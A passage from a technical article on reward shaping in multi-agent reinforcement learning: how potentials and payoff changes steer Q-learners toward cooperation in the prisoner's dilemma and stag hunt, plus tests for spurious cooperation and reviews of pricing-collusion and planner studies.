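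They tested the method with a small network and a discount factor of 0.8. After training against the random opponent, the network played against itself while exploration fell from 0.5 to 0.01. In the five runs they show, it went from always defecting to Pavlov. It took a different route from the players in the theorem, first learning to cooperate in CD, then in DD and CC, and returning to defection in CD only after about 6,000 training steps. This suggests that optimistic defectors can also reach Pavlov with a network, but five runs are too few to estimate how reliably.

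### When each agent has its own table

The theorem's main limitation is that it assumes self-play, in which the players share one table of values and so become willing to cooperate in the same round. Two agents with separate tables would also do this if they started with identical values and never explored, but any difference between them can leave one agent cooperating alone.

For example, suppose two agents have the potentials of 15 and 25 from above, with 15 for CD and DC as well. Defecting starts 0.1 points ahead in the first agent's table and 0.2 points ahead in the second's. After 20 rounds, the first agent cooperates in DD, while the second still defects and earns 4. This raises the second agent's estimate for defecting by 0.026, which undoes about five rounds of decline. The first agent's estimate for cooperating falls, so it goes back to defecting and tries cooperating again on roughly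 every fourth visit to DD. Between these attempts, the second agent's estimate for defecting falls by only about 0.015, so the first agent's repeated attempts to cooperate strengthen the second's preference for defecting.

Lower potentials for CD and DC could prevent this. If they are below about 12, exploiting an offer lowers the second agent's estimate for defecting instead of raising it. The first agent would then make fewer offers, because it would lose more from each failed attempt. No published experiment appears to have tested this choice.

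*Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation* (Barfuss and Meylahn, 2023) studied agents that learned separately, without reward shaping. They used Expected SARSA, which resembles Q-learning but values the next state by the average value of its actions, weighted by how often the agent takes each one. The agents remembered one round and started from random value tables.

They first removed the randomness from learning by updating each estimate with its exact average. With a discount factor of 0.99, at most 40–50% of the starting tables led to Pavlov, and only when the learning rate and ε were both below about 0.1. When the agents switched to a full best response at every step, at most 4 of the 256 possible strategy pairs led to Pavlov. Agents that learned more slowly, using only part of their information at each step, were thus much more likely to end up cooperating.

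Barfuss and Meylahn then restored the randomness by letting the agents learn from samples of actual play. Each agent kept its strategy fixed for a batch of rounds, such as 2,048 or 4,096, before updating it. The share of pairs playing Pavlov rose to more than 80%. At first, some pairs settled on each of the three equilibrium strategies, but the shares playing grim or always defecting declined over time. The noise apparently pushed pairs out of those two strategies more easily than out of Pavlov.

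Agents that learned from batches took about 100,000 rounds to reach high levels of cooperation, while agents that updated after every round took about a million. Barfuss and Meylahn suggest that Sandholm and Crites used too few rounds and too little exploration in 1996 to see much cooperation. The advice to explore as little as possible also has limits, because in Barfuss and Meylahn's simulations an ε of 0.3 led to little cooperation, but an ε of 0.03 made learning slower than intermediate values did. Higher learning rates sped up learning but in some cases reduced cooperation.

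### Does the start matter in the long run?

If noise can move agents from one equilibrium to another, the effect of their starting values may eventually disappear. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, studied separate Q-learners whose learning and exploration rates never fall. Such agents don't settle permanently, so the relevant measure is the share of time they spend in each pair of strategies.

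They proved that, with a low enough learning rate, the agents can always move from any pair of strategies to any other, provided each strategy is a best response to something. From this they conjecture that the shares of time approach the same long-run values from any starting values. If so, a fixed potential cannot change those long-run shares, because it is equivalent to different starting values. It can only affect how the agents behave before they reach them. With a low learning rate, this may still cover the whole period a designer cares about, since the agents rarely switch strategies.

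Meylahn and Schäfer predict which strategies will dominate by comparing how far the preferred action leads the other in each equilibrium. The smaller this lead, the more easily noise reverses it. When compared with extensive simulations, their predictions scored 0.85 to 0.95 on a measure of classification accuracy where 1 is perfect.

A rough version of this comparison helps to explain the results above. The table shows Pavlov's smallest lead in any state and the lead of always defecting, which is the same in every state:

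| Game | Slip rate | Pavlov | Always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bertrand and colleagues | 0.01 | 0.72 | 0.20 |
| Bertrand and colleagues | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Barfuss and Meylahn (payoffs 1.5, 1, 0, −0.2) | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Running example | 0.05 | 0.38 | 1.00 |

In Bertrand and colleagues' game, Pavlov loses its advantage at a slip rate of about 0.17, which fits the lack of cooperation at 0.2. Pavlov has the larger lead in one of Barfuss and Meylahn's two games, which fits its growing share.

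The running example is less favourable to cooperation. Cooperating with a defector earns a full point less than defecting there, so permanent defection is hard to disturb. This comparison suggests that agents that learned for long enough would defect more often than they cooperated. The unshaped learners in the 2008 experiment mostly cooperated after 40,000 rounds, but that may have been too early to see the long-run shares of cooperation and defection. The comparison also ignores how much the estimates fluctuate in each equilibrium, so it is only a reason not to assume that the 80% figure carries over.

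### How fast the push fades

Each update multiplies the weight of an estimate's starting value by 1 − α, where α is the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.01, the weight halves after about 69 updates. This assumes that the value of the next state does not depend on the same estimate.

When a state leads back to itself, as DD does under mutual defection, the agent updates its estimate toward the reward plus 0.9 times that same estimate. Part of any error therefore carries over into the target, and at a learning rate of 0.01 each update multiplies the error by 1 − α(1 − γ), or 0.999. The error takes about 693 updates to halve. At a learning rate of 0.02, it takes about 346, compared with about 34 when the target is fixed.

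These are updates to one estimate, which can be far fewer than the number of rounds. Two defectors that cooperate by mistake in 5% of moves visit CC so rarely that 69 updates there would take more than 27,000 rounds. The potential therefore fades first in the states the agents visit most. Two defectors soon lose the optimistic estimates in DD that make them try cooperation, although their estimates in CC may still be high.

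This helps explain why the result of the 2008 experiment depended on the learning rates. The shaped agent's learning rate was 0.01 and its partner's was 0.02, so the partner adjusted twice as fast as the shaped agent's optimism faded, and could learn from the offers while the shaped agent was still making them. At a rate of 0.005, the partner would have needed nearly 1,400 updates to halve its errors in a state like DD, twice as many as the shaped agent. The shaped agent would then have adapted to a partner that had hardly changed.

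Reducing both learning rates does not solve this problem, because both processes slow down equally. A designer who controls only one agent should make it learn more slowly than its partner is likely to, although the agent will then cooperate for longer with a partner that never responds. Babes and colleagues published results for only one pair of rates, so the required difference is unknown.

Differences in learning rates also matter for agents that follow a gradient. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) studies populations whose strategies depend on the other player's last move. In one example, a population with equal learning rates reached a condition that guarantees it will end up always defecting. With varied rates, a population moved toward tit-for-tat instead, though the paper's theorem did not guarantee it would get there.

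### Potentials that change during training

A designer can prolong the push by changing the potential while the agents learn. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, use the term

γΦ(s', t') − Φ(s, t),

where t is the time at which the agent arrived in the old state and t' is the time at which it reaches the new one. The terms still cancel, because the agent gives back exactly what it was credited with on arrival, so the game's equilibria stay the same.

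If the designer raises the potential of CC by 10 while the agent is in another state, the agent's next move to CC brings 9 more points than before. For an agent with a table, this has the same effect as adding 10 to both estimates for CC mid-training. The new push fades at the same rate as the original, and the designer can renew it as often as needed. Renewing it in DD would be more useful for agents that have stopped trying to cooperate, because they lose their optimism there first.

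Devlin and Kudenko showed that agents can settle on a policy even when the potential keeps changing. In a maze, a single agent received a new random potential for each square it entered. It still learned the shortest route of 41 steps, though more slowly than without shaping. They also gave random potentials to two Q-learners in a version of the earlier coordination game where the safe route gives a reward of 5. Without shaping, the agents learned to coordinate in fewer than 10% of cases. With random potentials, they did so more often, even when the potentials favoured the state reached by failing to coordinate. The agents never settled on failing to coordinate, which is not an equilibrium.

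The random potentials contained no useful information about how to coordinate, so they must have improved results by disturbing the agents' exploration. A test of a designed potential should therefore include a random one for comparison. Otherwise, the designer may credit the design with an improvement that any disturbance would have produced.

A changing potential also has drawbacks. Devlin and Kudenko proved that no table of starting values can reproduce it, so the designer has to keep adding it to the rewards throughout training. The theorem of Bertrand and colleagues covers only the starting values, so it can't be used to predict which outcome agents will reach after a later change. Restoring an agent's optimism also makes its value estimates wrong again. If the designer keeps doing this and the partner never learns to cooperate, the agent will keep making offers and earning 0 for them.

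## Testing whether the learned cooperation holds

When a training run ends in cooperation, the designer still has to find out why. The shaping potential may have led the agents to a cooperative equilibrium of the original game, an error in the code may have changed the game, or the agents may not yet have learned that they can get more reward by defecting. A plot of rewards can look the same in all three cases.

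### A potential left on the final state

In a game of known length, agents that can see the round number should learn to defect in the last round. Suppose the designer uses Pavlov's potential, 30 after matching moves and 28 after a mismatch, but forgets to set it to 0 when the game ends. If the partner cooperates in the last round, cooperating is worth 3 + 0.9 × 30 = 30 and defecting is worth 4 + 0.9 × 28 = 29.2, leaving out the old state's potential, which the shaping term subtracts either way. The shaped reward therefore favors cooperating, even though defecting earns one point more in the game itself.

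The error also affects every earlier round, because the leftover potential acts as a substitute for future rounds that the game doesn't have. Pavlov is then an equilibrium of the shaped game even if the game lasts only one round.

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, traced the problem to the term γ^N Φ(s_N), which remains after the other potentials cancel in a game of N rounds. The agent's moves affect the final state s_N, so this term can change which moves are best. In his single-agent example, one end state has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and another has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. The agent prefers the second whenever γ exceeds 10/99.

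He also showed that the error can create a new equilibrium in the coordination game that Devlin and Kudenko used. Deliberate failure becomes an equilibrium if the state for failing to coordinate has a large potential M, the other states have potential 0, and the game ends in that failure state. Without discounting, any M above 20 is enough, because failing then yields M − 10 and coordinating yields 10.

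The remedy is to set the potential to 0 wherever an episode stops, including where the training code cuts an endless game into pieces. The same state can keep its usual potential when it occurs mid-episode. In the running example, the last shaping term after a matching round is then 0 − 30 = −30. The designer should keep this term, even though it may look like a bug. Grześ recommended a final shaping reward of 0 in his doctoral thesis but later rejected the idea, because the potential of the next-to-last state can then cause the same problem.

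The designer can check for this error by adding up the discounted shaping terms of each finished episode. The total should be −Φ(s₀) whatever moves the agents made.

### The wrong discount factor

The terms also fail to cancel if the shaping uses a different discount factor from the learner. If the learner uses 0.9 and the shaping uses 1, each round adds an extra reward of 0.1Φ(s'), which does not shrink over time. With Pavlov's potential, the extra reward is 3 points for reaching a matching state and 2.8 for a mismatch, so defecting against a cooperator still earns 0.8 points more than cooperating.

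Grim's potential is 30 for CC and 10 for every other state, so the same error adds 3 points in CC and 1 point elsewhere. An agent now gets 6 points for mutual cooperation, 5 for exploiting a cooperator, 2 for mutual defection and 1 for cooperating alone. This turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, and the agents may cooperate only for that reason.

In most of the simulated factory experiments in *SAT-MARL*, Ritz, Phan and colleagues (2020) used a discount factor of 0.95 for the agents' learning and 1 for the shaping. They considered the practical effect of this mismatch negligible, based on a scenario in which both factors were 1. But the agents' whole reward consisted of differences in potential, so there was no separate game whose equilibria the mismatch could change. Their result is therefore little evidence that a mismatch is harmless in a social dilemma.

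A related error arises when an algorithm maximises average reward per round instead of a discounted total. A shaping term with γ = 0.9 then adds −0.1Φ(s) per round on average, which is −3 in matching states and −2.8 in mismatching ones. This slightly favours mismatches, the opposite of what the designer wanted. With grim's potential, the term adds −3 in CC and −1 elsewhere, so permanent cooperation and permanent defection both average 0, while two agents that take turns exploiting each other average 1. For average rewards, the term should use γ = 1, because its total then stays bounded and its average goes to 0.

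### Genuine and spurious cooperation

Correct code can still produce cooperation that is not an equilibrium. In *Algorithmic collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) call collusion between pricing algorithms genuine when high prices rest on a scheme of rewards and punishments, and spurious when the algorithms are missing an opportunity to earn more.

In one simulation, two sellers offered the same product, with a unit cost of 1 and buyers willing to pay up to 2. The sellers were Q-learners without memory, so they could not retaliate. When they explored at random and started from neutral estimates, prices almost always fell to about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost. When all their estimates started above the true values and they did not explore at random, prices settled much higher. The same happened with learners that had one period of memory and a discount factor near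 0. Adding random exploration brought prices closer to cost.

Shaping carries the same risk, because a high potential is equivalent to optimistic starting estimates. A designer can check for it by repeating the training under conditions that rule out a cooperative equilibrium. In the running example, this means removing the agents' memory or lowering the discount factor to 0.3, including in the shaping term. If the agents still cooperate about as often as before, their cooperation in the main experiment may not depend on retaliation either.

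Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) ran this kind of control in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, using learners that explored at random. They measured profit on a scale from 0% for competition to 100% for monopoly. Patient learners earned about 85%, but those with a discount factor of 0.35 earned only 16%. The limited choice of prices alone could produce up to 12%. Learners without memory also made only modest gains.

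### Freezing one agent

A more direct test is to stop one agent from learning and calculate the other's best response. In the running example this takes four steps:

1. Read the frozen agent's preferred move in each of the four states.
2. Give each state a starting value, such as 0. Then repeatedly replace each value with the larger of the two moves' values, where a move is worth its payoff in the game plus 0.9 times the value of the next state. Stop when the values no longer change.
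3. Check whether the other agent's learned move is the better one in each state, and if not, how much its strategy loses.
4. Swap the agents and repeat.

If both agents always cooperate, each could earn more by switching to always defecting, so their cooperation is spurious. Two tit-for-tat players pass the test after both have cooperated (CC), because neither could earn more by changing strategy, but they fail it after one has defected (CD) or both have (DD). Two Pavlov players pass in every state. The designer should also repeat the calculation with the accidental moves that exploration causes.

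Calvano and colleagues (2020) applied this test to agents with 225 states and 15 prices. In about half of the 1,000 runs of their main experiment, both agents played best responses in the states they normally visited. The agents very rarely played best responses in every state, but the average loss was only 0.2% in the states they normally visited and 1.8% across all states. In a large game, the size of the loss is therefore more informative than whether the agents pass the test.

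The same calculation can show whether learning is unfinished. A designer can add Φ(s) to each of the agent's shaped estimates and compare the results with the exact values. If an agent cooperates because it estimates the value of defecting in CC at 29 when the true value is 40, more training will probably end the cooperation.

Calvano and colleagues treated learning as finished when neither agent's preferred move in any state had changed for 100,000 periods. In the middle of their range of settings, this took 850,000 periods on average. The agents' exploration rate fell toward 0, which allowed them to settle. Agents that keep exploring may never settle, so a designer should freeze them at many points in the run and report how often each pair of strategies appears.

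### Forcing a defection

The freeze test shows whether an agent would gain by defecting. To find out what deters defection, the designer turns off learning and exploration, waits until the agents are cooperating, and makes one of them defect once. Both agents then follow their learned strategies. Without the defection, each agent would earn 30 from that point on.

| Both agents play | What follows the forced defection | Defector's return |
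|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Both cooperate again at once | 31 |
| Tit-for-tat | They take turns defecting | about 21 |
| Grim | Both defect forever | 13 |
| Pavlov | Both defect once, then cooperate | 29.2 |

Only the Pavlov pair both punishes the defection and returns to cooperation. The defector loses just 0.8 points from the punishment, so the designer should look at the sequence of moves as well as the returns.

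In their 2020 pricing simulations, Calvano and colleagues forced one agent to cut its price for a single period. The other agent cut its price in response, and in most cases both returned to their old prices after five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases and lowered the first agent's discounted profit by 3–4% on average. After a small forced cut, both agents lowered their prices further before raising them again. This further drop makes sense as punishment but is hard to explain if prices were merely drifting back to their old level.

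Epivent and Lambin found that these algorithms punish price increases as well as undercutting, so a price drop after a disturbance is not always a response to undercutting. Calvano and colleagues discuss this finding in a 2023 paper. They still class the behavior as genuine collusion, since grim strategies do the same, but they find it puzzling that agents learn it by trial and error.

More recent tests therefore include more controls. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) also forces price increases and permanently holds one agent's price just above the competitive level. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) applies forced price cuts and increases to 1,024 trained pairs, then repeats the tests on new pairs made of agents from different training runs. If the new pairs react in the same way, the original partners did not have to learn that reaction together.

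### Removing the shaping

Another test is to remove the shaping and continue training. If cooperation depended on the altered payoffs, it should break down. But simply switching off a potential-based term leaves each of the agents' estimates too low by Φ(s). For example, two Pavlov players would value cooperating in CC at 0, although it is worth 30. Their preferred action would then earn more than they expect, so they might keep cooperating without learning much about the alternative.

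The designer should therefore add Φ(s) to every entry for state s when the term is removed. An agent with a fixed potential then continues exactly as it would have with the term in place, by the equivalence that Devlin and Kudenko extended to several agents. To test the code, the designer can copy the agents, remove the term from one copy and correct its tables, and give both copies the same random numbers. Apart from rounding errors, the two copies should make the same moves in every round. If they don't, the term is not potential-based for these learners.

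A payoff-changing term has no such correction, so the designer can instead fill the tables with the exact values from the freeze test, calculated from the game's own payoffs, and continue without the bonus. Two agents that learned to always cooperate because of a 2-point bonus would then prefer to defect in every state. The same test also works for schemes where a planning agent hands out the rewards and the designer switches that agent off after training.

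Training must continue long enough to expose a wrong estimate. With ε = 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.01, an agent that prefers to cooperate in CC needs nearly 1,400 rounds there to halve the error in its estimate for defecting.

### Changing the partner

Agents that cooperate with their training partner may fail to cooperate with others. In 2020 experiments, Calvano and colleagues paired trained agents with new partners and let them keep learning without random exploration. The agents' profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, which suggests that each original pair had learned its own way of coordinating. The gain then recovered to somewhat below its original level in less than a tenth of the original training time. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) cites work by Eschenbaum and colleagues in which competitive pricing replaced collusion when algorithms met new opponents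 outside training. Designers should therefore report results both immediately after a change of partner and after further learning.

Partners can differ in fewer ways when there are only two moves. Two Pavlov players from different runs will cooperate at once. But if a Pavlov player meets a grim player and one of them slips, both defect in the next round. Pavlov cooperates after every mutual defection, while grim keeps defecting. From then on, Pavlov averages 0.5 points a round and grim averages 2.5. A designer who looked only at the original pairs could count the runs that produced these two players as successes.

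New partners should include fixed strategies, such as the nine scripted opponents in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, and a partner that plays the best response to the frozen agent. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) found that Q-learning can produce policies that still collude with an opponent that plays its best response to them. Policies trained with UCB, a rule that favours actions the agent has tried less often, also colluded with their training partners, but best-responding opponents could often exploit them.

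The partner's learning rate needs a separate test because Babes and colleagues found that their result was sensitive to it. If the shaped agent learns at a rate of 0.01, the designer could try partners at 0.005, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04. If cooperation appears at only one of these rates, the designer needs to know how fast the partner learns to rely on the shaping.

### Reporting the results

The average payoff over several runs can be a value that no run produced. If 60% of runs end with two Pavlov players earning 2.80 a round and 40% end with two defectors earning 1.07, the mean is 2.11. Percentiles are better, but as the 2008 experiment showed, they can jump when only a few runs change. The designer should also report the share of runs that ended in each pair of strategies.

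Reliably estimating the share of runs that end in cooperation requires many runs. If the share is 70%, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about 3 percentage points with 1,000 runs and 9 with 100. Even with 1,000 runs in each group, a fall in the share of bad runs from 26% to 24% could easily be due to chance.

Researchers should report both players' scores in the game's original payoffs. With Pavlov's potential, steady cooperation gives a shaped reward of 0 per round and steady defection gives −2, so shaped scores are hard for readers to interpret. Reporting only one player's score can also hide exploitation of the other.

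The comparison group should be unshaped agents with equally optimistic starting values, such as 30 in every state. Copying the potential into their tables state by state would only test the code again. Equally optimistic starting values matter because, in the 2020 study by Calvano and colleagues, agents learned to collude almost perfectly without any potential when all estimates started at the same high value and random exploration was off.

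| Symptom | Likely cause | Deciding test |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that see the round number cooperate to the end | The final state kept its potential | Add up the shaping terms of each episode |
| Copies with and without the term make different moves after the table correction | The term uses the wrong discount factor or is not potential-based | Compare the discount factors and recalculate the payoffs |
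| Agents cooperate without memory or at a very low discount factor | Optimistic estimates are still wrong | Calculate the best response to a frozen partner |
| A forced defection goes unpunished | The agents cooperate unconditionally | Check whether defecting forever would earn more |
| One forced defection ends cooperation for good | The agents play grim | Read the learned moves in all four states |
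| Cooperation fades with more training | Learning had not finished, or noise moved the agents to another equilibrium | Compare estimates with exact values at several points |
| Agents cooperate only with their training partner | The pair learned its own way of coordinating | Pair agents from different runs |
| Cooperation depends on the partner's learning rate | The shaped agent adapts before its partner does | Vary the partner's rate and keep the agent's fixed |
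| Agents with the same high starting value in every state cooperate as often | Optimism produced the result, not the potential's design | Compare the shares of cooperative runs |

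## Changing the payoffs when selection is not enough

If a game has no cooperative equilibrium, or its agents learn in a way that potential-based shaping cannot influence, the designer has to change the payoffs. In a small game, the designer can calculate in advance how large the change must be.

### Making cooperation dominant

In one round of the running example, defecting earns one point more than cooperating whatever the other player does. A payoff-changing term can reverse this and make cooperation dominant, which means better against any move by the other player. The designer can add a bonus b for cooperating, add the other agent's reward with a weight w, or have both agents transfer a fraction t of their rewards to each other:

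| Change | Both cooperate | Defect on a cooperator | Cooperate with a defector | Both defect | Cooperation is dominant if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | never |
| Bonus | 3 + b | 4 | b | 1 | b > 1 |
| Weight | 3 + 3w | 4 | 4w | 1 + w | w > 1/3 |
| Transfer | 3 | 4 − 4t | 4t | 1 | t > 1/4 |

The last two thresholds are equivalent, because an agent that keeps 75% of its own reward and receives 25% of the other agent's reward gives the other's reward a third as much weight as its own.

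The bonus and the weight can exist entirely inside the learning algorithm, where they take no points from any agent. A transfer moves real points between agents, but when both cooperate, each receives as many as it gives away.

The required bonus depends on the scale of the payoffs. If all payoffs double, the bonus has to exceed 2, while the other two thresholds stay the same. The weight assumes that both agents measure reward in the same units. If the other agent's rewards are scaled to half their true size, the weight has to exceed 2/3.

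### How the price varies between games

Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, proposed a measure of how much the payoffs must change. They add α times all players' combined payoff to each player's own payoff. The selfishness level is the smallest α at which the outcome with the highest combined payoff becomes a Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomises.

They showed that the level depends on how much a player gains by deviating from that outcome, compared with how much the group loses. In the running example, defecting on a cooperator gains 1 point and lowers the combined payoff from 6 to 4, so the level is 1/2. This agrees with the weight of 1/3 above. The combined payoff includes the player's own, so an α of 1/2 puts a weight of 1.5 on the player's own payoff and 0.5 on the other's, a ratio of 3 to 1.

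For n players who each pay a cost c to give a benefit b to every other player, the level is c/(b(n − 1) − c). With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, it falls from 1/2 with two players to 1/26 with ten, because each act of cooperation helps more players.

In a public goods game, players contribute to a fund, which is multiplied by a fixed factor and divided equally among them. If the factor is 2, the level rises from 0.5 with four players to 0.8 with ten, because each player gets back a smaller share of what it contributes.

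The level is infinite in some games, such as Cournot competition, in which companies choose how much to produce. If one company slightly raises its output above the amount that maximises joint profit, its own profit rises by much more than the joint profit falls. The ratio of its gain to the joint loss grows without limit as the increase gets smaller, so no finite α makes the exact optimum an equilibrium, although a large α can bring the companies close to it.

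A designer may have to change the payoffs more to make cooperation a dominant strategy than to make it an equilibrium. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) calculates the largest share of its own reward that each agent can keep if cooperation is to be dominant, which is 75% in the paper's running example.

Consider a stag hunt with payoffs of 4 for hunting together, 3 for foraging while the other hunts, 1 when both forage and 0 for hunting alone. Its selfishness level is 0 because hunting together is already an equilibrium. But hunting becomes dominant only if agents transfer more than a third of their rewards, a larger share than in the prisoner's dilemma. A designer who can steer the agents to the good equilibrium with potential-based shaping doesn't need these transfers.

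Willis and colleagues also let each agent transfer different amounts to different partners. They found that games with many players can look alike but differ greatly in how much reward the agents must share. In some, the necessary share does not grow with the number of players, while in others the agents may have to share almost all of their reward.

*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) extends the measure to games with many states. Agents never need to keep less than 1/n of their own rewards, because at 1/n every agent is already maximising the group's total. In one example where agents choose how much to contribute, a moderate exchange of rewards produces partial cooperation, and full cooperation requires a larger exchange.

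### A bonus for mutual cooperation only

The terms in the first table make an agent cooperate with anyone, including a partner that always defects. If the game repeats and the agents have memory, the designer can instead give a bonus m only when both cooperate. Mutual cooperation is then worth R + m, and Pavlov is an equilibrium if

γ > (T − R − m)/(R + m − P).

In the running example, a bonus of 0.5 lowers this threshold from 1/2 to 1/5. With a discount factor of 0.9, the bonus also raises Pavlov's lead over defecting after a matching round from 0.8 to 1.75 points, which makes it easier for a noisy learner to keep cooperating.

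The difference in the required bonus is larger when the temptation payoff is 5. With that payoff, Pavlov is normally not an equilibrium at any discount factor, but a bonus of just over 0.1 points for mutual cooperation makes it an equilibrium at γ = 0.9. Making cooperation dominant in a single round of the same game requires a bonus of more than 2 points.

The conditional bonus also leaves agents a reason to retaliate. Cooperating with a defector still earns 0, so an agent can learn to defect after being exploited. A 2-point bonus for every cooperative move removes the reason to retaliate, and the agents may learn to cooperate unconditionally. If the designer later withdraws the bonus, unconditional cooperators have no defence against defection, while a Pavlov pair in the running example is still in equilibrium.

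Permanent defection also remains an equilibrium with the conditional bonus, so the designer may still need a potential to lead the agents away from it.

### Temporary and permanent payments

Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018), in *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, trained a planning agent that watches two learners and raises or lowers each one's reward by up to 3 points. The planner estimates how these payments will change the learners' next updates, and adjusts the payments to raise the learners' combined payoff from the game. They also tested what happens when the payments stop.

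The learners had no memory. Each had a single parameter that set its probability of cooperating, starting at 25%, and followed the gradient of its expected reward. One of the games was the running example, played as a series of single rounds. The table shows the average probability of mutual cooperation over ten runs, first after 4,000 episodes and then after another 4,000 with the planner switched off:

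| Game | Without planner | With planner | After switching it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.004% | 98.7% | 0.48% |
| Chicken | 3.7% | 99.0% | 53.8% |
| Stag hunt | 0.004% | 99.1% | 99.6% |

Cooperation lasted in the stag hunt because it was already an equilibrium. The planner only had to steer the learners toward it. In the prisoner's dilemma, memoryless agents have no cooperative equilibrium, so the learners went back to defecting.

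Some learners in chicken may not have finished changing, since mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium of that game either and the results varied widely between runs. The 53.8% therefore does not show that half of the cooperation was stable. The decline was incomplete even in the prisoner's dilemma, where the combined payoff was still 2.60 instead of 2, which means the two learners' probabilities of cooperating added up to about 30%.

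A permanent intervention need not be large. In the prisoner's dilemma, the planner changed rewards by an average of 0.77 points a round over training, and the changes shrank as training went on. At first, cooperation was rare and the planner rewarded it. Once the learners usually cooperated, punishing the few defections required less total change to rewards than rewarding cooperation did, and the planner stopped rewarding mutual cooperation.

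Baumann and colleagues also tried a planner that could only move points from one learner to the other. Mutual cooperation fell to 91.4% in the prisoner's dilemma and 69.2% in the stag hunt. The stag hunt results varied widely, probably because the method worked in some runs and failed in others. They say cooperation fell because redistribution cannot make mutual cooperation more attractive to both learners, or mutual defection less attractive to both.

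Most of these results assume that the planner can calculate the learners' expected rewards exactly. When it had to estimate them from play, mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma dropped to 61.3%, and the average payment rose to 3.31 points a round.

### Rewards from other agents

Agents can also reward each other without a central planner. One method is gifting, which gives each agent extra actions that pass some of its reward to others. *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (2021) credits Lupu and Precup (2020) with introducing it. In the 2021 paper's stag hunt, agents without gifting often learn to forage rather than hunt. A gift during training can encourage the recipient to try hunting by making it less risky.

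In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, a gift can change the recipient's best move only if it depends on what the recipient does. If the gift is unconditional, the recipient still gains one point by defecting. If an agent instead gave its partner 1.5 points for cooperating, the partner would do better to cooperate, and the giver would still gain, because the partner's cooperation is worth 3 points to it. But without later rounds or a binding promise, a selfish agent does better to keep the 1.5 points once its partner has cooperated, just as it does better to defect in the original game.

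Agents can also send each other evaluations instead of points. Hostallero, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Inducing Cooperation through Reward Reshaping based on Peer Evaluations*, let each agent tell its peers how much better or worse a round turned out for it than expected. Each peer averages the evaluations it receives, multiplies the average by a weight β, and adds the result to its own reward. In one round of the running example, an agent's choice changes the other's reward by 3 points and its own by 1. For cooperation to be the better choice, β must therefore exceed 1/3, the same threshold as when an agent counts the other's reward directly. Hostallero and colleagues acknowledge that a positive weight can keep an agent from its best individual result.

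Altmann and colleagues designed DRIVE, a method in which agents exchange reward in amounts that adjust to the payoffs. An agent that did at least as well as expected reports its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour subtracts this from its own average reward in the current stage of training and sends back the difference. The first agent adds the difference to its reward, and the neighbour subtracts it from its own.

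Suppose one agent keeps exploiting another, earning 4 while the other earns 0. The exploited agent sends back 0 − 4 = −4, which leaves the defector with 0 and the exploited agent with 4. This swaps T and S, so cooperating now earns 3 or 4 and defecting earns 0 or 1. The swap works however the payoffs are scaled, whereas MATE, an earlier scheme in which agents exchange tokens of a fixed value, needs a token value of at least 1 in this game, or 2 if the payoffs double.

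The full swap requires repeated exploitation, because the penalty grows only as the exploited agent's average falls. If that agent has cooperated successfully until now and averages nearly 3, it sends back about −1. The defector then keeps about 3 points, no less than it would have earned by cooperating.

In 20 runs per setting, three of four patterns of changing rewards hardly affected how DRIVE agents learned. The fourth caused brief drops in cooperation when it shrank the rewards almost to zero. DRIVE relies on agents reporting honestly, and Altmann and colleagues note that one false reply could impose an undeserved penalty.

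### When changing one agent is enough

In a stag hunt, the designer may need to change only one agent's rewards. Suppose each agent gets 4 if they hunt together, an agent that forages always gets 1, and an agent that hunts alone loses 8. A selfish agent does better by hunting if it believes its partner will hunt with a probability above 75%. A prosocial agent, which also counts its partner's reward, has a lower threshold: 37.5% if it weights both rewards equally.

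If both agents start with a 50% belief that the other will hunt, two selfish agents forage and two prosocial ones hunt. With one of each, the prosocial agent starts out hunting alone. Its partner joins in if its belief rises above 75% before the prosocial agent's own belief falls below 37.5%. One prosocial agent makes it possible for both to end up hunting from more starting points, but doesn't guarantee it.

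Peysakhovich and Lerer found the same pattern with neural-network learners in more complicated games. In one, two agents moved around a five-by-five grid, where a plant gave 1 point to whoever reached it. If both agents reached a stag together, each got 5 points, but an agent that met it alone lost points. In another, agents could pick a young plant for 1 point or let it mature, when picking it would give both agents 2 points. The other two games, one of them a version of Pong, rewarded agents for continuing a joint streak that became riskier as it grew. The researchers compared pairs with no, one and two prosocial agents, and found that one prosocial agent could help lead both to the better equilibrium.

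In the language-model experiment described earlier, an agent trained to influence its partner's learning brought about cooperation in the stag hunt without any change to its own rewards. All five pairs learned to hunt together, and both agents earned about 3.96 a round, compared with an average of 1.30 without this agent.

The same method had the opposite effect in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* reports that the agent learned to exploit its partner, earning 3.96 while the partner earned 0.10. Two ordinary learners playing each other earned 1 each. An agent that can influence its partner's learning will use that influence to bring about cooperation only if cooperation earns it the highest reward.

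The study therefore also tested a version in which mutual cooperation gave the influencing agent its highest payoff. The partner's payoffs stayed the same. All pairs then cooperated, and the partner earned 2.86 a round. The influencing agent's score of 5.88 includes the added reward, so it overstates what the agent earned in the original game.

Rewarding the influencing agent with the sum of both payoffs did not work, as the agent cooperated while its partner defected. Cooperating raises the sum by 2 whatever the partner does, so the agent has no reason to make its cooperation conditional. With a reward for mutual cooperation only, the agent still does better to defect against a defector, so it has a reason to teach its partner to cooperate.

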